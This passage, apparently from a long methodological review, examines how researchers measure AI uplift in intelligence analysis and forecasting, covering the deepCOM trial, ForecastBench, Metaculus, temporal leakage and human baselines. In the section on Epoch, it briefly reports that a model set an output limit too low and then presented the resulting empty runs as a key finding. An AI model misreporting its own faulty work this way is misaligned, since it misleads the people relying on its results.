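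The AI group scored over six and a half points more than the control group on average. Each question was worth one to three points, so the gain was somewhere between 10% and 31% of the maximum. The AI group did better on 20 of the 21 questions, but the strength of the evidence varied with the kind of answer required:

| Kind of answer | Examples | AI group compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| A short fact | "Insurgents"; "between 100 and 400" | Better, with strong evidence |
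| A fact with several possible answers | "Syrian air force"; "cruise missiles" | Better, with weaker evidence |
| A longer argument | Explanations that depend on unclear information | No statistically significant difference |

Nitzl and colleagues concluded that the tool's benefit shrinks as the information becomes more complex and ambiguous, which may be right, but their results don't establish it. If the gain were 12 points on factual questions and 7 on arguments, each with a margin of error of 8, only the first would be statistically significant. But the difference between the two gains would be 5 points with a margin of about 11, so the true gains could easily be equal.

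The time limit also complicates the comparison. Participants had an average of 71 seconds to research and write each answer, and both groups completed fewer and fewer questions towards the end. An argument takes longer to write than a one-word answer such as "insurgents", and deepCOM could speed up only the research. With two hours, the AI group might have outperformed the control group on the arguments, or the control group might have matched the AI group on the facts.

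### Better probabilities, or just more reading?

The AI group's probability ratings were also closer to the experts' overall, but the difference was significant for only two of the individual topics. One statement was that the gas might have been something other than sarin, chlorine or a mixture of the two. The experts almost unanimously rated this "highly unlikely", as did most of the AI group. The control group's average answer was "unlikely".

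This apparent gain in inference may have come simply from the AI group reading more. For one of the two topics, the American air strike that followed the attack, Nitzl and colleagues suggest that the control group judged less reliably because it had read fewer articles. The trial can't show whether the tool would improve the judgment of people who already knew the relevant facts.

The AI group gave better answers than the control group but wasn't detectably more confident. The opposite happened in the horse-racing experiment, where confidence rose without a gain in accuracy. The experts, who had all the time they wanted, were more confident than the students on every statement. Nitzl and colleagues suspect that the students in both groups knew they hadn't read everything.

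### When the answer is "none"

Two of the 21 questions were traps. One asked which other nations took part in the American air strike, and the correct answer was "none". The other asked what signs there were of a conventional explosion without a release of poison gas, and an acceptable answer was "nothing". The AI search got both wrong because, as Nitzl and colleagues explain, the model always finds some passage that could answer the question.

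That is a serious fault in an analyst's tool. If an analyst on the railway bridge case asks who helped group B, she needs to know that none of the reports mentions a helper. If the tool gives her the most plausible name instead, the police could pursue an innocent person. Checking the citation might not reveal the mistake, because the article would be real and would mention the name.

However, the users didn't necessarily repeat the tool's mistakes. Since the AI group beat the control group on every question except one, it must have done better on at least one of the two trap questions. Some users may have checked the source and rejected the tool's answer, or more of the control group may have left the question blank. Two questions are too few to estimate how often the tool invents an answer when there isn't one.

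### Thirty minutes against nearly four hours

The experts took an average of 3 hours and 49 minutes. Nitzl and colleagues compare this with the AI group's 30 minutes and say it can be assumed that AI saves time. Taken literally, the figures would mean the tool made people 7.6 times as fast.

But the control group also finished in 30 minutes, because the researchers ended the task then. By the same calculation, keyword search would have saved just as much time. The experts had no deadline, and their answers defined full marks. They spent about four and a half minutes per article, while the students had about 30 seconds per article to answer the factual questions. The AI group matched the experts' standard on only two of the 21 questions.

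To measure time saved, researchers would have to let both groups work until they reached the same standard. Suppose everyone works until they have found 16 of the 20 facts about the bridge. If people with the tool take 40 minutes on average and people without it take 70, the tool saves 30 minutes at that standard. It might save more or less at a higher one. In the German trial, the AI group thought the tool could speed up analysis, rating this 3.9 out of 5, but that rating is an opinion and doesn't measure time saved.

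### How far the German result carries

The trial tested one tool on one event. Everyone in the AI group had all three functions, so the trial can't show which of them helped. Participants' comments suggest that it wasn't the automatic highlighting. Three people said they gave up on it, for reasons such as it labelling people as places.

Participants also worked on their own computers at a time they chose, so someone in the control group could have used a chatbot, but the time pressure and the need to cite an article from the set would have made this less useful.

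Fifty articles may also be too few to show the tool's full value, since a person can get through that many with a keyword search. Nitzl and colleagues expect keyword search to become unworkable with several thousand texts. They also assume that experienced analysts would find the tool more valuable than the students did, but no experienced analyst used it in the trial, and results from the cyberattack trial described earlier weakly suggest the opposite.

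DeepCOM is now old, since the paper was submitted in December 2024 and the tool's highlighting relied on a type of language model that Google published in 2018. It found passages and shortened articles, whereas a current AI agent can read all 50 articles, compare the conflicting accounts and draft the whole assessment. The gain on short factual questions is good evidence that even limited tools help hurried readers, but the lack of a clear gain on arguments is little guide to what today's models would do.

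### Studies with working analysts

The students in the German trial were serving soldiers but not yet analysts. Researchers have recruited working analysts for a few related studies, most of them small.

*SmartBook* (2023) describes an early AI system for drafting situation reports. Its studies involved ten military personnel with one to ten years' experience writing intelligence reports, and current and former members of Canadian government boards, who represented the readers. Among other things, evaluators judged whether the questions the system used as section headings were strategically important. Ratings like these can show that professionals find a draft useful, but not whether an analyst who starts from it ends up with a more accurate report.

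The largest of these studies, *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026), tested a lesson about AI rather than an AI tool. It uses a case from December 2025 to explain why analysts need to recognise AI-generated images. After a minor earthquake, someone posted an AI-generated picture of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster, England. Network Rail stopped trains until it had inspected the bridge, which delayed 32 services.

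Thirty-two analysts employed by the US government judged whether 40 images were real or AI-generated. An expert then gave them a 30-minute lesson on common flaws, such as malformed hands and inconsistent shadows, and they judged another 40. Accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72% (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 15.4 points). Most of the improvement was on real photographs, where accuracy rose by 14.2 points. Since about half of the images were real, the gain on fakes must have been only about 4 points.

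With 32 people making about 80 judgments each, the study was large enough to detect an improvement but too small to estimate its size precisely. Half of the analysts saw one set of images first and half saw the other, so the gain can't be due to an easier second set. Practice could explain part of the gain, because nobody judged both sets without the lesson in between. The images came from generators available in 2024 or earlier, so the lesson might help less with newer fakes.

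The useful result for anyone setting a human baseline is how easily a short lesson raised this one. Suppose a company tests an AI detector and finds that analysts who use it score 81%, compared with 72% for analysts who don't. The 9-point uplift would be real, but an agency could have got the same improvement from a half-hour lesson. A control group that had taken the lesson would show whether the detector adds anything more.

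A Brazilian pilot study came closer to testing an AI tool with analysts, but the analysts did not use the tool. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) gave four air force image analysts a ten-question multiple-choice test about radio waves and antennas and let them consult the official manual. They gave the same test to an AI system that searches the manual and runs on a laptop without an internet connection.

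| | Correct answers out of 10 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst 1 | 10 | 26 |
| Analyst 2 | 10 | 42 |
| Analyst 3 | 10 | 23 |
| Analyst 4 | 8 | 15 |
| AI, giving only the answer | 8 | 7.1 |
| AI, also giving reasons | 8 | 20.3 |

The system matched only the lowest score among the four analysts, who averaged 9.5, although the paper's summary describes it as matching the human score. It was faster than all four when it gave just a letter for each answer. When it also wrote a justification, which Dantas and colleagues consider essential for checking its work, it took longer than analyst 4 to get the same score.

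A sample of four is too small to show how good such analysts usually are. Three perfect scores out of four are compatible with anywhere from about 19% to 99% of analysts getting full marks. The test would also be poor at measuring how much the system improves accuracy, because three of the four analysts had no room to improve. It could still measure whether the system saves them time. Dantas and colleagues plan a second stage in which the same analysts use the system to write a report on a target, a task they rated 6 out of 7 for mental demand when they did it by hand.

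The pilot also shows why an agency's AI may be weaker than the public's. Analysts can't send classified images to a company's servers, so the pilot used small models that run on a laptop, the best of which was Qwen 2.5. Testing a leading commercial model could overstate what such an analyst would gain at work, while testing a laptop model would understate what a stalker with an ordinary subscription could do.

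Neither the American nor the Brazilian study compared working analysts who had AI help with working analysts who didn't, so the randomised evidence on AI tools for this kind of work still comes mainly from studies of students.

### Inferring facts about private people

Analysts also infer facts about individuals, such as where they live or what they believe, from records that don't state them directly. The experiment with forum users described earlier tested whether AI can identify an author. A newer study tested what AI can infer about a person whose data it already has.

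Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, recruited 465 Americans who agreed to let an app analyse some of the data on their phones. Language models then made five inferences about each person, on subjects such as health, money, religion and relationships. The participants judged whether the inferences were true:

| Participant's verdict | Share of inferences |
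|---|---|
| Accurate | 48.8% |
| Somewhat accurate | 16.7% |
| Neither | 3.6% |
| Somewhat inaccurate | 13.1% |
| Extremely inaccurate | 17.8% |

Some of the accurate inferences were very specific, such as a medical condition and the drug the person took for it. Others could apply to millions of people, such as one describing a suburban homeowner with a moderate to high income. Nearly a quarter concerned the user "or someone close to them", which makes a statement easier to get right.

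The 48.8% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same statements would be true of someone else. Researchers could measure this by also showing each participant the inferences written about a stranger. If people accepted 49% of their own and 35% of the stranger's, much of the apparent accuracy would come from statements that fit many people. If they accepted only 5% of the stranger's, the system would have inferred a great deal from the phones.

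Radway and colleagues cite earlier research in which large data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information, correctly identified people's gender and age group 24.4% of the time. The brokers answered different questions using different data, so the two figures don't show that the language models were twice as good. Neither figure is a human baseline, because no investigators examined the same phones.

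The result of comparing the system with human investigators would depend largely on how much time the investigators had. The system took an average of 2.7 minutes per person. An investigator could barely start reviewing someone's calendar and contacts in that time, but with a full day she might well make more accurate inferences than the system.

Radway and colleagues regard their accuracy figures as a lower bound, because they used freely available models, a small sample of each person's data and little computing power. More data and better models would probably allow more inferences. The share that are correct would also depend on the confidence threshold a company sets, since reporting only the most likely inferences raises accuracy. The study didn't measure recall, so it's unknown how many sensitive facts the models missed.

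### Measuring AI against an employee's work

So far, analysts have used AI as a tool. Kruus and colleagues think it's on track to automate strategic analysis, and they classify the factual questions that an automated system would answer for a government. But an uplift study like their preliminary one can't by itself show that a job is ready for automation, because the participants may be catching the model's mistakes. To show that, researchers need to give the model the whole job and judge its work as they would judge a person's.

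Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used a list of the requirements that an employee's work would have to meet, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over to AI (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

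In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra...*, Hong (2026) reports that in a second round a few weeks later, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. Still, none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task.

A model can average 82% and still fail every task, because it passes a task only if it meets every requirement. Suppose a task has ten requirements and the model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each. It would meet all ten only 14% of the time ($0.82^{10}$). The requirements it misses may also be the important ones. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. An analyst who made a similar mistake might report that a militant group had gone silent when her own search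 had missed its messages.

AI's relative performance depends on the human baseline. Hong found that two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, which is probably the task closest to an intelligence analyst's work. An organisation could reasonably use either model in place of the contractor, but not for work that must meet its own employees' standard.

The employee standard is also stricter than an ordinary human baseline because it describes what Epoch expects, and a person doing the same task might sometimes fall short of it. If employees averaged 90% on their first drafts, the gap between them and Claude Fable 5.2 would be 8 points, not 18. To measure the actual gap, Epoch would need to have employees do all the tasks and have someone grade the work without knowing whether an employee or the model produced it.

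The choice of tasks also affects the scores. Hong and colleagues at Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the set because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. This keeps the test difficult but leaves only work that AI hasn't yet mastered. The average score therefore understates how much of Epoch's work AI can do, and someone who looked only at that average might miss progress that had already changed people's jobs.

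None of this measures uplift, because nobody compared employees who had the models with employees who didn't. A draft that fails the standard can still save hours if its faults are easy to see and fix. If the faults are hidden, as the experiment's output limit was, checking the draft might take as long as doing the work without it. In the October round, the models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that required judgment. That resembles the pattern in the German trial, although the tools and the work were very different.

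Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. Researchers may use a model to grade the reports in an uplift trial to save money. If that model favours AI-written text, it will give the AI group higher marks for reports that are no better, and the researchers will mistake the difference for uplift.

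## AI forecasts compared with human forecasts

Forecasting allows a cleaner comparison with humans than any other inference task. A researcher can put a question such as "Will group B attack another railway bridge by March 31?" to the public, superforecasters, a prediction market and a language model on the same day. The researcher can then score all their forecasts against the outcome, without writing an answer key or relying on expert consensus.

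A clean comparison can still be imprecise. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compared forecasts for 16 American elections on the day before the vote. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086, and Polymarket, a large prediction market, had a score of 0.101. Both scores assume the more likely result in Alaska, where votes were still being counted. The two favoured different candidates only in Iowa, where the superforecasters gave the winner a 52% chance and the market gave him 43%. If he had lost, the superforecasters' lead would have shrunk from 0.015 to about 0.004.

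### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute has run a comparison called ForecastBench since 2024. Each round has 500 questions. Half are "market questions" taken from forecasting platforms, many of them about one-off political events. The rest are "dataset questions", which a program generates from data series such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict. Entrants submit probabilities before anyone knows the outcomes.

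Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) report in *Foresight Arena* that superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096 on the 2024 questions and the public had 0.121. The best models scored about 0.122 when they could see the crowd's forecast on market questions, and 0.136 when they couldn't.

Today's models answer different questions from the ones the superforecasters answered, so the institute adjusts scores for difficulty. On a market question, it subtracts the market's squared error from the forecaster's. Suppose the market gives an event 80%, a forecaster gives it 70%, and it doesn't happen. The forecaster's adjusted score is

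$$0.7^2 - 0.8^2 = 0.49 - 0.64 = -0.15$$

A negative number means the forecaster beat the market. The institute then converts the averages to an index on which always forecasting 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100.

By October 2025 the gap had narrowed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported scores of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for the superforecasters. The superforecasters had made no new forecasts since 2024, and their score had changed only because the scoring method had. The models' scores were improving by about 0.016 a year, and at that rate they would match the superforecasters in late 2026. A later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, projected parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

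### Has parity arrived?

On the available tests, AI systems appear to have matched superforecasters a few months earlier than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that it could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, and combines forecasts from several models. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

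"Can't distinguish" is a weaker claim than "equal", because a test with wide margins of error can miss a real gap. The institute acknowledged this. It also acknowledged that its comparison becomes less reliable each year because all the human forecasts date from 2024.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, emphasized that second point in its reply, *Not So Fast*. It had already argued in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that the 2024 exercise understated how well people can forecast. The superforecasters faced many questions under severe time pressure and didn't work in teams, and only about eight answered each question. A basic Good Judgment project uses at least 16, who can update their forecasts. The company has an obvious interest in the argument, but teamwork did improve accuracy in the IARPA tournament. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters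 for autumn 2026, but no results appear to be public yet.

In one test, the forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by giving the same new questions to a team of professional forecasters and a team of AI "bots". Metaculus hides the professionals' answers so that the bots can't copy them. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's scores since the series began, where a score of zero would mean that the two teams did equally well.

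| Tournament | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference had a p-value of 0.935, which implies a margin of error of roughly 6 points either way. Either the professionals or the bots could still have a modest real advantage, but a gap as large as those in 2025 is very unlikely.

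These scores are for teams of ten. Four of the ten professionals each outscored every individual bot. The choice of bots also matters a great deal, because a team of all 274 scored −12.08. An agency that bought an average forecasting bot would not get superforecaster accuracy.

In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster de Neufville (2026) withdrew a claim from a year earlier that the best AI models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. By then, AI agents held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest. De Neufville also works with a company that makes such an agent, which is a possible conflict of interest.

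### A harder opponent

Matching superforecasters is different from beating the market. ForecastBench entrants see each market's price from ten days before the deadline and could submit it as their forecast. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the public data, Dominus (2026) calculated that an entrant who did this would score 70.9 on the index in August 2026. Superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6.

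The benchmark's own simple test models scored 51.5 without the market price, hardly better than always forecasting 50%. With the price they scored 68.1, still less than they would have scored by copying it. Most of their apparent skill on these questions therefore came from the market. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and some mentioned them in their reasoning.

Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the price they were shown. That count includes models going back to 2024, so it is weak evidence about the best current systems. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters appeared to beat the price clearly, and neither result remained significant after correcting for running 527 tests. Dominus argues that both should be judged without the correction, because other people had singled them out beforehand. This argument is fair for the superforecasters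 but less convincing for Cassi's system, which the institute had singled out for doing well on the same leaderboard.

The superforecasters' apparent advantage of 0.017 is based on 57 resolved forecasts, and more would settle whether it is real. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that a researcher needs about 350 for an 80% chance of detecting a 0.02 advantage over a market.

In June, before the parity announcement, a preprint from a small research group, *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), reached a similar conclusion about models. It found that superforecasters added at least ten times as much information as the models did, though this finding is based on only one round of human forecasts.

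Trading results are harder to interpret. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite an experiment in which six models traded with real money for 57 days. All six lost between 16% and 31% on one market, but the average loss on another was about 1%. A trader can lose money on good forecasts by betting too much or at the wrong moment, so a Brier score measures judgment better.

The market's strength matters less for intelligence work than it seems, because analysts usually have no market price to copy. For example, there is no busy public market for predicting which small militant group will split next. A model's score when it is given a market price may therefore exaggerate how much it would help an analyst.

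### People with an AI assistant

These contests compare AI with people, so none of them measures uplift. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports the main randomised trial of AI help for forecasters. In the trial, 991 people answered six forecasting questions and could consult an AI assistant throughout. One group's assistant, built on GPT-4 Turbo, followed the methods of superforecasters. A second group's assistant used the same model, but the researchers had told it to be overconfident and to neglect base rates. The control group had an older, weaker model that gave no forecasts.

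In the published version of their study, Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) report that both of the stronger assistants, one good and one deliberately bad, improved accuracy by 24% to 28% over the control group. Without one unusually influential question, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the bad one by 29%.

Bad advice helped a surprising amount, perhaps because any discussion of probabilities made people think harder, or because the bad assistant still supplied useful facts. The control group may also have been a weak baseline. Its members had neither a search engine chosen for the task nor a current model, so the trial measured the gain over a weak chatbot and can't show the gain over an analyst's usual tools.

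The small number of questions is a bigger weakness than the control group. Suppose an event has a true chance of 30%. The control group says 30%, and an AI assistant persuades the other group to say 50%. If the event happens, the AI group scores 0.25 and the control group 0.49 (lower is better), so the bad advice appears to have improved accuracy. With 500 people in each group, the difference would be highly statistically significant, because everyone's score depends on the same chance outcome. Recruiting more people doesn't fix this, but asking more questions does. Schoenegger and colleagues called for more research because of the outlier.

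No one appears to have published a repeat of the trial with current models. The closest successor is a tournament, summarised in NYU Stern's *Can AI Outperform Humans at Strategic Decision-Making?*, in which people and models judged which of two projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would do better. The best model was right nearly four times out of five and the best person about three times out of five. Teams of people and AI did no better than the best model alone. That result doesn't measure uplift, because a team could gain a lot from the model and still do worse than it.

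### Combining the two

An agency could also collect human and AI judgments separately and combine them. The *hybrid confirmation tree* is a simple way to do this for yes-or-no questions. One person and an AI answer independently. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, derive how accurate this should be. If each person is right with probability $p_H$ and the machine with probability $p_M$, and their errors are independent, the tree is right with probability

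$$p_H p_M + p_H^2(1-p_M) + (1-p_H)\,p_M\,p_H$$

The first term covers cases in which the first person and the machine are both right. In the other two, one of them is wrong and the second person picks the right side. Say that people are right 70% of the time:

| | Machine right 80% of the time | Machine right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of three people | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Machine alone | 80% | 90% |
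| Hybrid confirmation tree | 82.6% | 86.8% |

The combination outperforms both alternatives when it uses the weaker machine, but people too often overrule the stronger machine when it is right. If accuracy is all that matters, the tree is no longer worthwhile once the machine's accuracy passes about 84%.

Berger and colleagues then applied the rule to six existing collections of human and machine judgments, two of them on geopolitical forecasting. One of these two used a statistical model and had 52 questions, and the other used a language model and had 422 questions from ForecastBench. In all six collections, the rule was more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments, but it was less accurate than the machine alone.

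One reason is that people and machines tend to make some of the same mistakes, so a second opinion catches fewer errors than the formula assumes. An agency may still want a person to approve every conclusion, for legal reasons or for accountability. The six collections suggest that this safeguard lowers accuracy when the machine is the better forecaster.

The tree also loses information by turning every probability into a yes or a no, whereas averaging probabilities keeps it. In an earlier study, *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* (2024), two models became 17% to 28% more accurate after seeing the median human forecast, but averaging the human and machine forecasts was more accurate still. Averaging brought no gain in the venture tournament, probably because the best model was by then so far ahead. Whether people add anything depends on whether they have information the model lacks, as an analyst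 with secret sources might.

### When the model already knows the answer

All of these comparisons fail if the model's training data includes the outcome, a problem called *temporal leakage*. Suppose group B splits in May, and a developer trains a model on text written up to August. In December, to avoid waiting for new events, a researcher gives the model April's news reports and asks whether the group will split by June. The model gives a probability of 95% and gets an almost perfect score, but its answer may only reflect May's news reports in its training data.

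Telling the model to pretend that it is still April doesn't solve the problem. The instruction changes the model's responses but not its parameters. The model can avoid mentioning the split and still give extra weight to the faction leader who later caused it. To set aside its later knowledge, it would have to identify what it learned from text written after April. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) cites research showing that telling models to "pretend not to know" doesn't reliably reproduce real ignorance.

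Search can also leak answers. A model that stopped training in March can still find an article from May, or one from April that an editor later updated. Even a small amount of leakage can affect a comparison. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of claims that AI had matched superforecasters, describes a system that scored 0.108 on ForecastBench questions that had already resolved, against 0.111 for superforecasters, where lower is better. Its developers found leakage in 1.65% of search results. If a system reads 20 results per question and leaks are spread at random, 28% of questions would include at least one. Leaks could produce the whole 0.003 lead by turning average forecasts into perfect ones on only about 3% of questions.

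Turning off search prevents a model from looking up the answers, but it tests a model that nobody would use for forecasting. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) gave models only the text of 3,000 Polymarket questions. On questions that resolved from June 30, 2025, which the study treats as safely beyond the models' training, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. Always stating the base rate would have scored about 0.216, so the models' skill scores were at most 0.15. However, the study lists a training cutoff of January 2026 for one of the models. Its training data could have included some of the answers, though it scored no better than the others.

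The surest way to prevent a model from already knowing the outcome is to ask about events that haven't happened yet, as ForecastBench and Metaculus do, but researchers must then wait for the results. Using a frozen set of documents is quicker. Researchers choose an event that happened after the model's training ended, give the model only documents published by a certain date, and block search.

Li, Li and Zhou tested models on the war that broke out in the Middle East at the end of February 2026. They chose 11 moments between February 27 and March 6 and wrote 42 questions whose answers they could later check, such as whether Iran would retaliate and whether Gulf states would become targets. For each moment, they gave the models the news that 12 outlets had published up to then, including conflicting reports and different outlets' accounts of the same event. The collection grew from 158 articles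 to 1,787, and they dropped the oldest articles when it became too long for the models to read.

The models were more reliable on economic and logistical questions than on political ones with many actors. On the day before the first strikes, for example, they all rated war as likely but differed on reports of progress in the Geneva talks. GPT-5.4 treated the military build-up as a possible bargaining tactic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave diplomacy a much lower chance, on the grounds that the deployment itself had made war harder to avoid.

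Filtering the articles by date may not have kept out all later news. In an answer quoted for February 28, Claude discusses the appointment of Mojtaba Khamenei as Iran's supreme leader, which the study's timeline places on March 3. Either the quotation is misplaced or later information got into the documents, perhaps through a web page that was updated but kept its original date. The researchers also picked the turning points afterward, so the questions may contain hints about what turned out to matter. A frozen set needs an independent check for both problems.

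Another difficulty is that human participants in a trial of AI assistance would remember the war. Randomisation would give both groups similar memories, but people who already know the answers have little room to improve. The war study had no human participants, so it provides a method for building a comparison but not a human baseline.

### Are these the right questions?

Intelligence customers rarely ask tournament-style questions. A minister is more likely to ask whether group B is "becoming a more serious threat", without giving a date or defining "serious". ForecastBench accepts only yes-or-no questions, and although some look ten years ahead, Good Judgment points out that most of those resolved so far are short-term. Many questions are also close to settled, with about half of the market questions in Dominus's data priced within five percentage points of 0% or 100%.

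The usual reply is that researchers can break a vague question into several precise ones, as Stastny and Lehner did with passages from American intelligence reports. For group B, researchers might ask whether it will attack another railway within 90 days or formally end its ceasefire, and whether police will find a new weapons store. Each question has a date and a clear answer, and together they bear on the minister's question.

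This works up to a point. Suppose two analysts both see a 30% chance of another railway attack. The first thinks that an attack would mean an 80% chance of a wider campaign, and that without one the chance would be 20%. Her overall probability of a campaign is

$$0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 38\%$$

The second analyst puts those two chances at 50% and 10%, so his answer is 22%. The two analysts give the minister quite different warnings but get identical scores on the railway question, because the score measures only their prediction, not their judgment of what the predicted event would mean. Adding questions helps only if the analysts' theories of the group lead them to different forecasts.

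Some events are also hard to classify as a yes or a no. Li, Li and Zhou gave each question about the war at least a week to resolve, but warned that "no" sometimes meant "not yet". A longer window could have changed some of those answers to "yes".

Choosing the precise questions is part of an analyst's job. According to Good Judgment, when it asked AI models to write forecasting questions, the questions relied on data that didn't exist and didn't make clear what would count as a "yes". If researchers write all the questions in an uplift trial, the trial can't show whether AI makes people better or worse at this part of the job.

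## Whether a published accuracy record can replace a control group

Suppose a company gives 100 students an AI system and 60 forecasting questions, and their average Brier score is 0.12. To find out how much the AI helped, the company could pay another 100 students to answer the same questions without it, or save the money and look up how accurate professional analysts have been. The Canadian government's analysts scored 0.074, so the company might conclude that students with AI are still much less accurate than professionals.

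### The case for using the record

Working analysts are hard to recruit, and their employers seldom let outsiders test them. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, writes that comparing analytic methods is easy in principle and difficult mainly because agencies so rarely create opportunities for it. Analysts who do join a trial have to leave their classified files at the office, whereas the published scores come from analysts doing their real jobs.

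The record is also large. Mandel and Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts, while the median uplift study that Paskov and colleagues discussed had 110 participants. The forecasts were made between 2005 and 2011, before chatbots could have influenced them, and this advantage grows as fewer people work without AI.

Researchers in a neighbouring field already use history this way. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models, using the frequency of past events, incident reports and case studies, and then estimates how much the models add. Experts review each scenario. The analogy is loose because the frequency of past attacks describes how much harm occurred, while a Brier score measures how accurately particular people answered particular questions.

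### What the shortcut assumes

Call the AI-assisted students' score $A$, the analysts' published score $R$, and the score that similar students would get on the same questions without AI $C$. Lower scores are better, so the uplift is $C - A$. The company has measured something else:

$$R - A = (C - A) + (R - C)$$

If the students would have scored 0.16 without AI, the uplift is 0.04, a clear improvement. But the published record is 0.086 better than that, so the company's comparison gives −0.046, and the AI appears to have failed.

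The shortcut gives the right answer only if $R$ equals $C$. In practice, this requires that the analysts faced equally hard questions with the same information, as much time and as much reason to try, and were scored under the same rules. They must also resemble the people whose unaided work the company wants to know about.

### Equally hard questions

A Brier score of 0.074 can be excellent or mediocre, depending on how often the events happened:

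| Share of events that happened | Score from always stating the base rate | Skill score of someone who scored 0.074 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.18 |

Tetlock and Mellers compare this to forecasting the weather in Phoenix, where it varies little, and in St. Louis, where it varies a lot. A forecaster can get a better score in Phoenix without being more skilled.

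Comparing forecasts with the base rate can even reverse their ranking. *Probabilistic forecasting of replication studies* tested statistical methods for predicting whether repeated experiments would again find a significant effect. One method scored 0.226 on economics experiments, and another scored 0.193 on philosophy experiments, which looks better because lower scores are better. But the second method's skill score was −0.007, slightly worse than always stating the base rate, while the first method's was 0.048. Both sets of experiments were small, so these results are weak evidence about the methods themselves.

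Converting accuracy to skill scores adjusts for the base rate but not for how predictable the questions are. Ten coin tosses, five of which come up heads, have the same 50% base rate as ten statements about whether the sun will rise or set in the next hour, five of which are true. Nobody can reliably get a skill score above zero on the tosses, but anyone with a timetable of sunrises and sunsets can get a perfect score on the statements.

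*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* reports that the larger study of the Canadian analysts found no support for the idea that easy topics explained their accuracy. That is reassuring about the analysts, but it doesn't show that their questions were as hard as the company's 60.

American analysts scored very differently on different questions. Mandel recalculated the results of the study that compared American intelligence reports with the agencies' prediction market:

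| Source of the forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Canadian analysts, on their own questions | 0.074 |
| Five American analysts, after reading the reports | 0.150 |
| American prediction market | 0.188 |
| Five American analysts, before reading the reports | 0.194 |
| American reports, as the five analysts interpreted them | 0.252 |

Students who scored 0.12 with AI would look worse than the Canadians and better than all the Americans. A company could choose whichever comparison suited it, since every figure in the table is a published score for professional analysts. Even the 0.150 is no better than the score from forecasting 18% every time, which is roughly the share of those events that happened.

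### Equal information

The Canadian analysts worked inside government, consulted officials and other experts, and often had years of experience in the region. Participants in a trial usually have only public sources and two hours. These differences seem likely to make the record too demanding a baseline, although it is less clear how much access to secret information matters. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler report that volunteers without clearances beat the analysts' classified prediction market, but this may be only because the project pooled the volunteers' forecasts better.

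Secret information can also mislead. In a comment on the review by technicalities and colleagues, one reader cites experiments in which people gave secret information more weight than public information and considered it higher quality. An analyst might learn from an intercepted phone call exactly when a militant group plans to attack, or she might take a boast too seriously because it is classified. Secret information probably helps a great deal on some questions and very little on others, so no single correction would convert a score based on classified sources into one based on public sources.

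A published accuracy record cannot replace a control group for aggregation tasks. A participant who reads 50 supplied reports can only be compared with someone who read the same 50, and there is no large published record of how many planted facts analysts find.

### Equal time, incentives and scoring

Two groups of analysts in the same government can work under very different conditions. Mandel points out that users of the American prediction market chose their topics, decided when to forecast, and could update whenever they liked. They also learned how accurate they had been. Analysts writing reports usually got their topics from managers, had to meet policymakers' deadlines, and might have no chance to update. They were also far more accountable for mistakes. A student who answers anonymously for an hourly wage works under a third set of conditions, and researchers can't tell from a published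 score how much each of these differences matters.

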